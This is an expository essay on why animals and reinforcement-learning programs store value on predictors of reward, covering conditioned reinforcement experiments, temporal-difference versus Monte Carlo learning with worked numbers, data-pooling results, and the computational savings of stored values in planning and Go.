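# Why Learning Systems Store Value on Predictors of Reward, and What It Costs

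## What it means to store value on a predictor

Animals learn from rewards such as food, and programs built with reinforcement learning, a branch of computer science, learn from rewards such as points in a game. In both cases, the learning spreads backwards from the reward to whatever regularly comes before it. A tone played before food, or a board position that usually leads to a win, starts to guide behaviour much as the food or the win does, and the learner may come to treat it as valuable in itself.

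The standard laboratory case uses a rat and a lever. In *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation*, Morrison, Bamkole and Nicola (2015) trained 48 rats in a small chamber. Every minute or so, a lever slid out of the wall and a light above it flashed. Eight seconds later the lever went back in and a drop of sugar water arrived in a receptacle beside it, whatever the rat did. Many rats nevertheless went to the lever and pressed it, and over a week of training the half most drawn to the lever came to press it more often and sooner. Late in training, the rats reached the receptacle within ten seconds of the lever's withdrawal on about 97% of trials, and those that pressed most did so as reliably as the rest, so they had not mistaken the lever for the sugar. Psychologists call approach to the signal *sign-tracking* and approach to the place where the reward will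 arrive *goal-tracking*. Every rat did some goal-tracking, so one animal can have both tendencies.

### The terms

The sugar is a *primary reward*, an outcome that the learner's built-in reward signal counts as good. The lever is a *predictor*, meaning a cue, object or state that has regularly come before a primary reward. In a program the reward signal is explicit, and Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes it as R(s, a), a number for taking action a in state s, where a state is the situation the learner is in. The aim is to maximize the expected sum of these numbers over all steps.

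Most steps earn no immediate reward, so a learner needs a way to distinguish those that lead to reward later from those that don't. It can store a number for each state, or for each action in a state, that estimates the reward to come. This number is a *stored value* (also called a "cached value"), and the table or neural network that holds all the numbers is the *value function*. Murphy uses "value function" for the exact expected sum, which the stored numbers only estimate. Unlike that sum, which is correct by definition, a stored value can be too high, too low or out of date.

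Instead of looking up an option's value, a learning system can work it out at the time of choice from a model of what leads to what. This is called *planning*, or model-based choice. A planning rat standing where two corridors meet would reason, in effect, that the left corridor leads to the chamber with the lever, that pressing the lever produces sugar, and that it wants sugar now, so it would go left. A rat that relies on look-up, with stored values of 0.8 for the left corridor and 0.3 for the right, also goes left, but it does so by comparing those values, without considering sugar.

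Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, makes a similar distinction between dynamic programming, which computes values from full knowledge of the environment's transitions and rewards, and reinforcement learning, which estimates them from sampled experience. But a program can compute values from a model in advance, store them, and look them up when it has to act. Its choices are then not planned in the sense used here, which requires the learner to work out the values when it chooses.

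A *proxy goal* is a predictor, or some other correlate of reward, that a learner pursues even where it no longer leads to the reward. The lever in the chamber is not yet a proxy goal, because sugar still follows its appearance every time. Pressing the lever achieves nothing, so the rat wastes a little effort, but it doesn't lose any sugar.

### From clicks and poker chips to an update rule

Long before anyone wrote a program based on the idea, psychologists had noticed that a signal of reward can strengthen behaviour, as reward itself does. In an early example from B. F. Skinner, cited in *Applied behavior analysis and the zoo*, a click that he had paired with food kept rats pressing a lever even when no food came. A predictor that can itself strengthen the behaviour that produces it is called a *conditioned reinforcer*. Clark Hull, a psychologist at Yale, included the same idea in his general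 theory of behaviour under the name secondary reinforcement.

The best-known demonstration also came from Yale, where John Wolfe taught chimpanzees in the 1930s to buy grapes from a vending machine with white poker chips. According to *Payday for Primates*, a popular account published in Natural History in 1947, the animals then lifted a heavy handle as readily for chips as for grapes, and did no work for brass slugs, which fitted the slot but bought nothing. One of them, Moos, earned 185 chips in ten minutes. Brosnan and de Waal (2005) also interpret the original experiments as evidence that chimpanzees respond similarly to the token and the food.

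According to the magazine, Moos almost always lifted the handle at least 100 times when he started a session with no chips, but he lifted it 13 times when the experimenter gave him 30 chips beforehand. A learner that stored one fixed value for a chip would not reproduce this difference. The value would have to depend on how many chips the learner already held.

Some writers took the chip to be a symbol and the chimpanzee's use of it to be a sign of higher mental processes. Skinner disagreed, and recalls in *Cumulative Record* that he conditioned a rat to behave in a similar way to show that ordinary conditioning could explain the result. Laboratories still reward animals with tokens because a token can be delivered immediately when the reward itself is delayed. In the experiments of *Inhibitory Control, Shifting, and Working Memory Updating Domains form Cognitive Phenotypes*, monkeys earned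 green tokens on a screen for correct choices. A token could appear at once where the monkey had touched, but the monkey got water only when the tokens had filled a bar.

Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, supplied the general algorithm. Earlier programs had used the method, but always as part of a larger system, and nobody had a theory of why it worked. The earliest and best known was Arthur Samuel's checkers player of 1959. Sutton studied the method on its own, as a way to make predictions. In his example, a forecaster estimates each day the chance of rain on the coming Saturday. Suppose the forecast is 50% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday. Under the conventional method, the forecaster waits until Saturday and compares both forecasts with the actual weather. Under Sutton's method, the forecaster corrects the Monday forecast on Tuesday, raising the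 estimate for days like that Monday, because Tuesday's forecast rests on later information.

Researchers had already proposed the same mathematics as a model of how animals learn that one event predicts another. Barto et al. (1990) examined this model as a method for solving engineering problems.

### Two trials worked by hand

In the form now standard for problems with reward, *temporal-difference (TD) learning* changes a stored value like this:

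V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the state the learner has just left and s′ is the state it has entered. V(s) and V(s′) are the values stored for them, and r is the reward received on the step between. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far the stored value moves at each update. The discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay, and at γ = 1 delay makes no difference. The quantity in square brackets is the TD error: what the learner got, plus what it now expects, minus what it expected before. (Sutton's 1988 version has no r or γ, since it predicts a single final outcome, and the error is simply the next prediction minus the last one.)

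The rule uses one stored estimate, V(s′), as part of the target for another, V(s). Researchers call this *bootstrapping*. The alternative is to wait until the trial is over, add up the reward that actually followed s, and move V(s) towards that total, G:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[G − V(s)]

A value learned this way is a *Monte Carlo estimate*. It does not use other stored values, so their errors cannot affect it, but the learner must keep every state it visits in memory until the trial ends.

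Kelleher and Gollub (1962) discussed the relation between primary and conditioned reinforcement in terms of chains of stimuli and responses in *A Review of Positive Conditioned Reinforcement*. The shortest chain on which the two update rules give different results has two cues. Cue A comes on, cue B follows, and then food worth 1 arrives and the trial ends. Let α = 0.1 and γ = 1, let every value start at 0, and let the end of the trial always have value 0.

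On trial one, the step from A to B brings no reward, and B has no stored value yet. The TD error is 0 + 0 − 0 = 0, so A stays at 0. The step from B to the end brings the food, so the error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 and B rises to 0.1. On trial two, the step from A to B brings no reward, but B now has a value of 0.1. The error is 0 + 0.1 − 0 = 0.1, so A rises to 0.01. When the food arrives, the error for B is 1 + 0 − 0.1 = 0.9, so B rises to 0.19.

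At the end of trial one, the Monte Carlo learner credits both A and B at once, because a total reward of 1 followed each.

| | A, by TD | B, by TD | A, by Monte Carlo | B, by Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After trial one | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| After trial two | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

TD learning is the slower method for A on this chain, and it would be even slower on a longer one, because value moves back only one link per trial. If the food keeps coming, both methods eventually reach 1 for both cues. People recommend TD learning because it saves data, but that saving depends on the learner having already learned about B through other routes, which this chain doesn't include.

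The chain shows where A's value comes from. On trial two, A gained its 0.01 when B appeared, before any food. B's stored value raised A's value, just as food raises B's. Conditioned reinforcement follows the same arithmetic. Suppose that after trial two the learner finds a new lever that switches on B and delivers no food. The state before the press has value 0 and B has value 0.19, so the press produces an error of 0 + 0.19 − 0 = 0.19. A learner that repeats actions after positive errors will press again. Many programs divide this work between the two parts Barto (1995) describes, a *critic* that learns to anticipate reinforcing events and an *actor* that adjusts behaviour to get more of them.

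The effect wears off by the same rule. Each time B comes on and no food follows, B's value drops by a tenth, first from 0.19 to 0.171. The actor still receives positive errors for producing B until enough such trials have passed.

### Information, reinforcement and pursuit

A predictor can carry information about reward, it can reinforce the behaviour that produces the predictor, and an animal can pursue it for its own sake. People often infer one of these claims from another, though evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

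A cue can be informative without being reinforcing. In *Preconditioned cues have no value*, rats first encountered one cue followed by a second, without reward, and only later received reward after the second cue. The first cue was now informative, because an animal that combined the two lessons would expect reward to follow it. When the rats could press a lever for two seconds of the first cue, they pressed little, and no more than for a control cue. They pressed considerably more for the second cue than for its own unrewarded control. The TD rule produces this pattern. When the first cue preceded the second, the second had a stored value of 0, so there was no value to pass back. When the second cue later gained value, the first was absent, so its value didn't change. A planner with a model of both links could have worked out that the first cue was worth having.

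When an animal works for a cue, its behaviour alone often does not show why. In observing tasks, animals respond to see a signal that tells them whether food is coming, though seeing it does not change whether food comes. *Paradoxical choice and the reinforcing value of information* offers two explanations. Either the information is itself reinforcing, or the "good news" signal has become a conditioned reinforcer through its pairing with food. In *Checking responses of goal- and sign-trackers are differentially affected by threat*, rats could press a lever for a cue that showed which of the other levers was currently rewarded. All of them checked more when wrong choices brought shocks. Once the shocks stopped, goal-trackers soon checked less while sign-trackers carried on. That looks more like reinforcement by the cue than a need for information, but it does not settle the question.

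A cue's power to reinforce behavior also varies. In *Sensitivity to food and cocaine cues are independent traits*, which tested more than 1,500 rats, rats of every type learned to poke their noses into a port to make the lever appear, and sign-trackers did it most. This much larger sample does not support the statement by Morrison and colleagues, based on earlier work, that a reward cue becomes an effective reinforcer only in sign-trackers.

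Some behaviour analysts doubt that reinforcers strengthen anything, and think they signal what comes next. *Reconceptualizing the Interaction of Behavior and Environment* discusses an experiment in which food at one location meant that the next food would be at another, and the pigeons moved on after eating instead of repeating the response that had just produced food. If predictors only provide information, an animal should drop one soon after learning that it no longer predicts reward, and proxy goals should be rare and brief. The animal may keep pursuing the predictor, however, if the predictor has a stored value.

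Reinforcement by a predictor does not by itself show that the animal wants the predictor for its own sake. Wolfe's chimpanzees worked for chips that still bought grapes, and ignored brass slugs that had never bought any. Natural History describes no trial with chips that had stopped buying food, which would have settled the question. The magazine does describe a monkey called Trader, who sometimes handed over chips for bread he would not eat, and even handed over worthless chips, usually when he had just eaten plenty of his favourite food. This is suggestive, but a full monkey may simply enjoy trading. A proper test breaks the link between predictor and reward, or makes the reward unwanted while the predictor is out of sight (psychologists call this *outcome devaluation*), and then measures whether the animal still pursues the predictor.

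One argument for storing value on predictors is that it saves data, because a learner can improve its early actions using what it already knows about the states they lead to. Another is that comparing two stored numbers takes less computation than tracing out the consequences of each option. The argument against is that it creates proxy goals, because a predictor keeps its stored value after it stops leading to the reward. Some also argue that learning over long delays does not require it, because a learner can credit an early action directly with the reward that eventually followed, as the Monte Carlo update credited A on trial one.

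## The case for storing value: learning from delayed outcomes with less data

On the two-cue chain, where only cue A led to cue B, TD learning was slower than waiting for the food. But most environments offer more than one route to a place. A rat that has entered a chamber a hundred times from various corridors has already learned most of what it needs to know about a new corridor once it sees that the corridor leads there. The argument for storing value on predictors is that experience from other routes can replace a great deal of direct experience of a new one.

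Cheikhi and Russo (2023), in *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning*, worked out how much data TD learning saves compared with Monte Carlo estimation, which they also call direct estimation. Direct estimation is slow because the learner cannot judge an action until all its effects have arrived. A company that wants to know how a welcome offer affects five years of spending has to wait five years. Its estimates also have high variance, because many things besides the action affect the final outcome. A single action often changes that outcome only slightly, so the learner needs many trials to detect the effect.

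An intermediate state helps with both problems. It arrives sooner than the final outcome, and much of the noise enters after it. A learner that already has a good estimate of the state's value can treat reaching it as a stand-in for the outcome. Medical researchers similarly measure a drug's effect on blood pressure instead of waiting for strokes. They call such a stand-in a surrogate, a term Cheikhi and Russo borrow.

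### One hundred web pages

Cheikhi and Russo's main example is a company choosing among 100 web page designs. The company randomly assigns each visitor to a design. The visitor either clicks through to a checkout page, which is the same for all designs, or leaves, and only a small fraction of those who reach the checkout buy anything. Cheikhi and Russo don't give click-through or purchase rates, so the ones here are illustrative. Suppose each design gets 1,000 visitors, 5% of them reach the checkout, and 4% of those buy. Each design then sends about 50 people to the checkout and makes about 2 sales, a sale rate of 0.2%.

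A direct learner estimates a design's sale rate by dividing its sales by its visitors. If a design has 1,000 visitors and a true sale rate of 0.002, its expected number of sales is 2. The standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.002 × 0.998), or about 1.41, which is 71% of the expected number. About one in seven designs with this same true rate would make no sales.

A TD learner splits the estimate in two:

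value of a design = (share of its own visitors who reach the checkout) × (share of all checkout visitors who buy)

The second factor is the stored value of the checkout. Across all designs, 5,000 people reach the checkout and about 200 of them buy, so the learner knows this factor to within about 7%. It has to estimate the first factor from the design's own 1,000 visitors. About 50 of them click, which gives a relative error of about 14%, much smaller than the error from a count of 2. Errors in two independent factors combine as the root of the sum of their squares, so the total error is about 15%.

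Going from 71% to 15% makes the variance about 21 times smaller. The direct learner would need about 21,000 visitors for each design, or 2.1 million in all, to do as well as the TD learner did with 100,000.

Stored value also helps with delay in this example. If buyers take a week to complete their payment, a direct learner has to wait a week to evaluate a new design. A learner that already has a value for the checkout can estimate the new design's sale rate on launch day from clicks alone.

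### How much pooling saves

Cheikhi and Russo prove a general result of which the web pages are one case. Take a set of recorded runs through an environment, each from a starting state to the end, and estimate the value of a state s by both methods. As the number of runs grows, the ratio of the squared errors approaches a fixed number:

(mean squared error of TD) / (mean squared error of Monte Carlo) → C(s)

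C(s) is called the *inverse trajectory pooling coefficient*. At its maximum of 1, TD learning saves no data, and the lower it is, the more data TD learning saves.

C(s) is a weighted average, over the states that can come after s, of the fraction of visits to each state that came through s. A later state gets more weight if runs from s visit it often and if much of the uncertainty about the final total is resolved there. So C(s) is low when the learner reaches the most heavily weighted later states mostly by other routes.

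For one web page, the average has two terms. All the visits to the page are its own, so the fraction for the page itself is 1. Only one checkout visit in 100 came from this page, so the fraction for the checkout is 0.01. With the illustrative numbers, 3.8% of the variance in a visitor's outcome comes from whether the visitor clicks, and 96.2% comes from whether a visitor at the checkout buys. The coefficient is therefore 0.038 × 1 + 0.962 × 0.01, or about 0.048, which is one twenty-first, as before. The same sum gives the saving for other numbers of pages:

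| Pages sharing the checkout | C(s) | Reduction in variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | none |
| 2 | 0.52 | 1.9 times |
| 10 | 0.13 | 7.4 times |
| 100 | 0.048 | 21 times |
| no limit | 0.038 | 26 times |

There is a ceiling because traffic from other pages doesn't help the learner estimate how many of this page's own visitors click. The top row has the same structure as the two-cue chain, with only one way to reach the later state.

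TD learning saves a lot of data when paths from different starting states merge at once, but none when they never meet before the end, because both methods then give exactly the same estimate. Cheikhi and Russo simulated the cases in between with a 20-step environment in which paths from different starting states stay apart for a set number of steps and then join. The later the paths joined, the less data TD learning saved.

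### Comparing two options

To choose between options, a learner only needs to know which is worth more, not how much each is worth. Stored values are especially good for making that comparison.

Suppose two corridors lead to the same junction, and the left one has a crumb worth 1 on the way. The rewards after the junction average 50, but the learner has stored a value of 60 for it. The learner will value the left corridor at 61 and the right one at 60, when their true values are 51 and 50. Both estimates are too high by 10, so the difference between them is still correct. A direct learner judges each corridor from separate runs, and luck after the junction differs between the two sets, so the errors don't cancel. If rewards after the junction vary by tens of points from run to run, a direct learner will need many runs to detect a crumb worth 1.

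Cheikhi and Russo measure this with the *trajectory crossing time*, which is the expected number of steps before runs from the two starting states have a state in common, when the runs are paired so that they meet as soon as possible. The runs need not reach the shared state at the same time. For large amounts of data, the squared error of TD's estimate of the difference is at most proportional to the crossing time. The squared error of the direct estimate grows at least in proportion to the length of the run, provided no single run passes through both states. If two corridors merge after two steps, a TD learner can compare them about equally well whether the maze continues for ten more steps or a thousand.

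Cheikhi and Russo measured both effects in a simulated environment of 120 steps, with five possible states at each step, random moves from one layer of states to the next, and noisy rewards. They gave TD learning and the direct method 2,000 runs each. TD's squared error was about 5 times smaller for the value of a starting state, and up to 100 times smaller for the difference in value between two starting states. The direct method's error for the difference grew linearly with the length of the environment, while TD's stayed level. The factor of 5 is roughly what pooling should produce, because runs from all five starting states mix in the later layers.

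These results apply to a learner that keeps a separate table entry for each of a finite number of states and fits its values to a fixed set of data. The exact ratio holds only in the limit of a large data set. Most modern programs use neural networks, which adjust the values of many states at once. Cheikhi and Russo point out that the main theoretical guarantee for such approximate value functions is that TD learning settles on values with a larger error than Monte Carlo estimation does. They add that experiments suggest TD often settles faster.

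### When the stored values keep moving

An animal, or a program learning as it acts, also faces a difficulty that doesn't show up with a fixed data set. Its stored values keep changing, and each new sample adds noise to them. Even if a TD learner started with perfectly correct values, its next few updates would make them worse. It is therefore not obvious that a learner gains anything by using these changing values as targets.

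*On the Variance of Temporal Difference Learning and its Reduction* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2026) shows that, at least in a simplified setting, temporal difference learning has no higher variance than Monte Carlo estimation. In each round, the learner samples a fixed number of short runs from every state. It then resets each state's value to the average, over that state's runs, of the rewards collected plus the discounted value stored in the previous round for the state where the run ended. The values never settle completely, but after many rounds their variance is no greater than that of Monte Carlo estimates made from the same number of full-length runs per state.

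Many rounds use more data than one set of Monte Carlo runs, so Pan and Schölkopf also compare several rounds of short updates with one round of long updates that uses the same total number of samples. If both procedures start from the same values, they have the same expected result, and the short updates have no more variance than the long updates.

The gain is larger when the short runs end in different states, because the errors in those states' values partly cancel in the average, whereas runs that end in the same state all share the same error. Pan and Schölkopf tested this on a loop of eight states, with eight runs from each state per round. When every run moved one state forward per step, all the runs from a given state ended in the same place, and TD learning was eventually no better than Monte Carlo. When they gave the learner a 25% chance of staying put at each step, TD became more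 accurate, even though the environment was less predictable.

This differs from the web-page example, where the saving came from everyone arriving at the same checkout, because the data arrive differently in the two cases. There, a state visited more often collects more data. In the rounds, every state gets the same number of fresh samples however many paths lead to it, so merging paths brings no extra data, and the learner can gain only by averaging over different endings. In both cases, TD learning saves data when an estimate draws on more independent runs than the state's own. Pan and Schölkopf say they don't know how far their results extend to more realistic sampling, such as a learner following one continuous path through its environment.

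### The same pooling can produce a wrong answer

The checkout's value is useful for judging every page only if the checkout is worth the same however a visitor reached it. Suppose one of the 100 designs misleadingly promises something free. It draws 10% of its visitors to the checkout, twice the usual share, but none of them buys, so the design's true value is 0.

A TD learner sees 5,050 people at the checkout, of whom 198 buy, so it stores a value of 3.9% for the checkout. It then values the misleading design at 10% of that, or about 0.4%, and each honest design at about 0.2%. It therefore ranks the misleading design first, although it is the worst of the 100.

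Even with a million visitors for each design, the learner would hold the same wrong estimate, only with more precision. If the company then showed the misleading design to everyone, sales would stop, and the checkout's stored value would fall only after enough people had left without buying. A direct learner would not make this mistake, but with 1,000 visitors per design it could not identify the misleading one, because about 13 of the honest designs would also have made no sales. With 10,000 visitors each, honest designs would average 20 sales, and the misleading one would stand out with none.

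The learner can avoid the error by using a more detailed state. It could store a separate value for "checkout, reached from design 37" instead of one value for "checkout". For an honest design, the estimate would then be (50/1,000) × (2/50), or 2/1,000, the same as the direct estimate. For the misleading design it would be 0, which is correct. But the relative error for honest designs would return to 71%, because designs would no longer share data. Cheikhi and Russo make this point about their own example: TD learning loses its benefit when the state records much of the past, and becomes biased when the state leaves out something relevant. They say it is an open question how a learner should balance these two problems when it has to learn its own state description from data.

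As a compromise, the learner could sort the designs into groups of ten and store one checkout value per group, which would still make the variance about seven times smaller. But if the misleading design shared a group with nine accurate ones, the learner would value it at 0.33% and the others at 0.16%, so it would still rank first in its group. Grouping solves the problem only if it separates the misleading designs from the rest, which would require identifying them in advance.

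Visitors behave the same way throughout this example. The estimate is wrong because the learner has treated two situations as one, not because a stored value is out of date. Such errors can also spread through bootstrapping, and they may build up in a long chain.

### Signals that bridge delays in animals

If animals store value on predictors, a signal that comes soon after an action should help them learn from a reward that comes much later. In the 1940s, the Yale psychologist C. Theodore Perin noted that early experiments on delayed reward differed strikingly in how much a given delay affected learning. His paper *A Quantitative Investigation of the Delay-of-Reinforcement Gradient* describes one in which John Watson found that animals learned to dig through sawdust to reach food just as easily when they had to wait for the food as when they got it at once.

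One explanation is that animals in some of these experiments were surrounded by signals of food while they waited. In 1948 G. Robert Grice published an experiment designed to remove such signals. His rats chose between a black alley and a white one, then waited for up to ten seconds in a grey section that looked the same whether or not they had chosen correctly. If they had, they found food at the end. Even a delay of a second or two slowed learning considerably, and with a ten-second delay some rats had not learned the task after more than a thousand trials.

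Grice then trained another group with a five-second delay but let the rats eat in a box of the same colour as the alley they had chosen. These rats learned much faster. In TD terms, the colour of the correct alley gained value in the box because food followed it directly there, so a rat got a positive error as soon as it entered an alley of that colour, before it ate.

But a signal can help an animal learn despite a delay without having any value of its own. In experiments that David Lieberman and colleagues reported in 1979, rats learned a maze even when the reward was delayed by a minute or more, if the experimenter picked them up just after they chose, or if a light or noise came on then. The same event followed both right and wrong choices, so any value it had could not have favoured the right one. Lieberman proposed that the event marked the choice in memory, so that the rat could connect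 the choice with the reward when it came. An experiment on delay therefore supports stored value only if the signals differ between the better and the worse choice, as Grice's colours did.

In second-order schedules, an animal completes several short units of work for each meal, and a brief signal marks the end of each unit. A related experiment with pigeons used brief lights paired with food to mark correct choices. According to a summary by Behaviorist Book Club, a website that digests research papers for practitioners, the lights improved the birds' accuracy most when food was infrequent and only a little when it was frequent. This fits the argument that stored value is most useful when primary reward is sparse. The same site describes an experiment on a different task in which similar signals made pigeons peck more slowly, so brief signals evidently don't strengthen every kind of response.

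Chain schedules put signals in a fixed order between the first response and the food, so experimenters can vary a signal without changing the delay. Bell and Williams (2013), in *Conditioned reinforcement in chain schedules when time to reinforcement is held constant*, trained pigeons on two chains. In some phases, one chain always ended in food and the other never did, so the signal in the middle link predicted whether food was coming. In those phases, the birds responded significantly more in the first link, the one furthest from food, although the overall chance of food had not changed. Three of the four birds responded faster in the first link than in the last. Bell and Williams conclude that only the reinforcing power of the middle signal, not time to food alone, can explain this.

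The birds' behaviour is good evidence that signals can sustain responding far from food, but the basic TD rule doesn't explain why the birds responded more in the first link when the middle signal was informative. If half the trials end in food, a middle signal that always means food has a value of 1 and one that never does has a value of 0. Their average is 0.5, which is also the value of an uninformative signal. The value stored for the first link would be the same in either case, so a plain TD learner would respond equally in both. Either the good signal strengthened behaviour more than the bad signal weakened it, or the birds found the information itself rewarding.

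### Whether the signals strengthen behaviour or guide it

Behaviour analysts who see reinforcers as signals of what comes next reject the idea that signals acquire value. Shahan (2010), in *Conditioned Reinforcement and Response Strength*, reviews the evidence and suggests that signals are better understood as signposts on the way to food. He also suggests that food itself may not strengthen behaviour either.

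One of his reasons concerns the persistence of behaviour. Many researchers think that the rate of a response is a poor measure of its strength and prefer to measure how well it holds up when conditions change. In *Rate of conditioned reinforcement affects observing rate but not resistance to change*, Shahan and Podlesnik (2005) varied how often pigeons could produce a signal associated with food. The birds responded more when signals were more frequent, but their responding was no more resistant to disruption, and where resistance differed, it was lower.

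In a different experiment, Davison and Baum (2006), in *Do Conditional Reinforcers Count?*, let six pigeons peck for food on two alternatives. Pigeons usually favour whichever alternative has just produced food, but only briefly. Across several conditions, Davison and Baum replaced a growing proportion of the food deliveries with the light that normally came with food. The birds showed a similar brief preference after the light alone, which the strengthening view explains as value the light had acquired from food. But in this work and a follow-up, when lights on one side meant that food was more likely on the *other* side, the birds switched sides after a light, whether or not it had been paired with food. Pigeons also switched sides after food itself in the experiment discussed in *Reconceptualizing the Interaction of Behavior and Environment*, which cites similar results with children.

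In *Local Effects of Delayed Food*, Davison and Baum (2007) then delayed the food itself. Five pigeons chose between two keys, with delays of up to eight seconds between a successful peck and the food. A longer delay on one key weakened the brief preference for that key after food, much as a smaller meal would have. But a longer delay on the other key strengthened that preference. If food strengthened a response by an amount that depended only on the food and its delay, the delay on the other key would make no difference. Davison and Baum conclude that food guides behaviour rather than strengthening it.

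This is a serious objection to the older idea that every reinforcer adds a fixed amount of strength, but a weaker one to TD learning. A TD error compares a reward with what the learner already expected. When food on one key takes longer to arrive, the whole situation is worth less, so the same food on the other key exceeds expectations by more, and a TD learner would also come to favour that key more strongly. Likewise, a learner whose state includes the side where the last light or meal appeared can store a high value for moving to the other side. The light would then seem to be guiding the learner, although its choices would still depend on stored values.

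The same reasoning helps explain why studies disagree about how the number of signals affects choice. *The effect of conditioned reinforcement rate on choice* (2007), a review, concludes that extra signals do not make pigeons prefer an option, and may even make them like it less, when the signals bring food no nearer. By contrast, *Matching and Conditioned Reinforcement Rate* (Shahan, Podlesnik and Jimenez-Gomez, 2006) found that pigeons' choices followed how often each option produced a signal of food, even though the rate of food stayed the same. The signals in the review were redundant because the birds already had as much reason to expect food before they appeared, whereas those in the 2006 experiment appeared when the birds were uncertain and gave them more reason to expect food. A TD learner would get a positive error only from signals that raised its expectations. The effect may be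 smaller in people. *An evaluation of methods for studying the effects of conditioned reinforcement* (Morris, Vollmer and Dallery, 2023) tested several versions of a similar procedure with human subjects, and even in the most successful version, their choices followed the signals much less closely than the pigeons' had.

The rats in *Preconditioned cues have no value* are the hardest to explain if animals work for cues only because cues guide them to reward. They worked for a cue paired directly with reward but not for the cue that had come before it. Both cues pointed towards reward, though the earlier one was a step further away, so an animal seeking guidance could have used either. The same rats took both tests, so their failure to work for the earlier cue was not a general failure to press for cues.

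## The case for storing value: deciding without working out the consequences

Stored values also reduce the computation a learner needs to make each choice. Without them, even a learner that knew exactly how its environment worked would have to trace the consequences of every option, which can take more computation than any animal or computer can manage.

### Counting the paths

A learner that has b options at every step and looks d steps ahead has b^d paths to examine. With four options and eight steps, that is 4^8, or 65,536 paths. If the learner has stored a value for each action, it can look up four numbers and take the action with the highest.

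| Steps ahead | Paths with four options | Look-ups of stored action values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 16 | 4 |
| 4 | 256 | 4 |
| 8 | 65,536 | 4 |
| 16 | about 4.3 billion | 4 |

Chance increases the number of possible sequences. If each of four actions can turn out in two ways, eight steps give 8^8 sequences, or about 17 million. A learner that stores values for states instead of actions needs a little more than look-up, because it also needs a one-step model to predict which state each action leads to.

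Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, describe stored values as a way to replace computation with memory. Building a tree of possible futures also takes up working memory, they note, and the demands soon become unrealistic as the tree gets deeper. They also call TD learning statistically inefficient, but they are comparing it with planning. This is compatible with Cheikhi and Russo's finding that TD learning saves data compared with Monte Carlo estimation. A planner that finds a corridor blocked can immediately re-evaluate every route through it, whereas a TD learner has to carry the change back through its stored values one visit at a time. The case for stored value over planning therefore rests mainly on the saving in computation.

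The figure b^d can exaggerate that saving. On an open grid where a learner can move in four directions, the 65,536 possible eight-step paths end on only 81 squares. A planner that works backwards from those squares and records the best total from each square needs only 816 evaluations, because it can reuse a recorded total wherever paths merge. In chess or in a forest, there are too many distinct situations to record.

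Rats behave as if looking ahead takes effort. At a junction in a maze, they often pause and look back and forth, and Dolan and Dayan report that rats that do this more learn better. At these junctions, cells in the hippocampus that normally signal the rat's location fire in sequences that represent the possible routes ahead. Rats pause less with experience, as one would expect if they gradually replaced planning with looking up stored values.

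### Searches that stop partway

A planner can also use stored values. It looks ahead as far as time allows, then uses a value function to score the states it has reached, instead of continuing to the end.

A rat plans two steps ahead in a small maze. It can enter the left room or the right room, and each room has two doors leading to different chambers. The right room contains a crumb worth 0.1. The rat has stored a value for each chamber and does not discount delayed rewards (γ = 1).

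| Route | Reward on the way | Stored value of the chamber | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left room, chamber A | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Left room, chamber B | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Right room, chamber C | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Right room, chamber D | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The rat first uses its model of the maze to list the four routes. For each route, it adds the reward along the way to the stored value at the end. Working backwards, it then gives each room the total of the better route through it, because it can choose the better door when it gets there. The left room is worth 0.8 and the right room 0.6, so the rat goes left. It has worked out two steps and used stored values for everything after them.

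Suppose somebody disconnects the sugar supply in chamber A while the rat is elsewhere. The chamber is now worth 0, but its stored value is still 0.8. The rat's two-step model and arithmetic are both correct, yet the rat goes left and gets nothing when it could have had 0.6 by going right. If somebody had blocked the door to chamber A instead, and the rat knew this, it would have gone right at once. This kind of planner adjusts immediately to a known change within its search, but a change beyond the cut-off can mislead it as easily as it misleads an animal that never plans.

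Searching further may not help if many stored values are wrong. Suppose one place in 1,000 has a badly inflated value, and the errors are independent. A four-step search with four options at each step reaches 256 endpoints and has about a 23% chance of including an inflated one. An eight-step search reaches 65,536 different endpoints and is practically certain to include several, and a planner that picks the highest total will tend to pick one of them. But the longer search also calculates more of the total from the model and relies less on stored values. Which effect is larger depends on how accurate the values are.

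In *The algorithmic anatomy of model-based evaluation* (2014), Daw and Dayan consider how brains might carry out such calculations, and how planning might be combined with stored values. Stored values can finish a plan that would otherwise run too long, and planning can improve the stored values, so the two need not compete for control of each decision. Daw and Dayan present this as a preview of work to come, since the literature offered mostly hints. One hint is that when a rat rests or sleeps, its hippocampus replays sequences of places, sometimes in reverse order. Dolan and Dayan discuss the suggestion that this is a planner training a store of values, as in an algorithm called DYNA. If so, the animal does the demanding calculation while it rests and looks up the result later.

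### What search adds to stored value in board games

Board games show how much a learner gives up by relying on stored evaluation, because the same program can play with or without search.

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself. A single neural network takes in a position and gives a probability for each move and an estimate of the chance of winning. Before each move, the program runs many simulations. Each simulation follows promising moves to a position the program has not yet examined, then averages the network's estimate for that position into the value of every move that led there. Earlier versions of AlphaGo also played quick games to the end from such positions, but AlphaGo Zero relied only on the network.

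With five seconds per move, the program was rated 5,185 on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means about a 75% chance of winning. The network alone was rated 3,055. It would almost never beat the full program, but it was only 89 points behind the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the European champion in 2015 using search. The comparison isn't a clean test of stored value, because the network alone picked the move to which it assigned the highest probability, without using its estimates of winning.

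AlphaGo Zero learned its value estimates from the winners of whole games, so they are Monte Carlo estimates and involve no bootstrapping. Any method that produces decent stored values, not just TD learning, will therefore save computation at the moment of choice.

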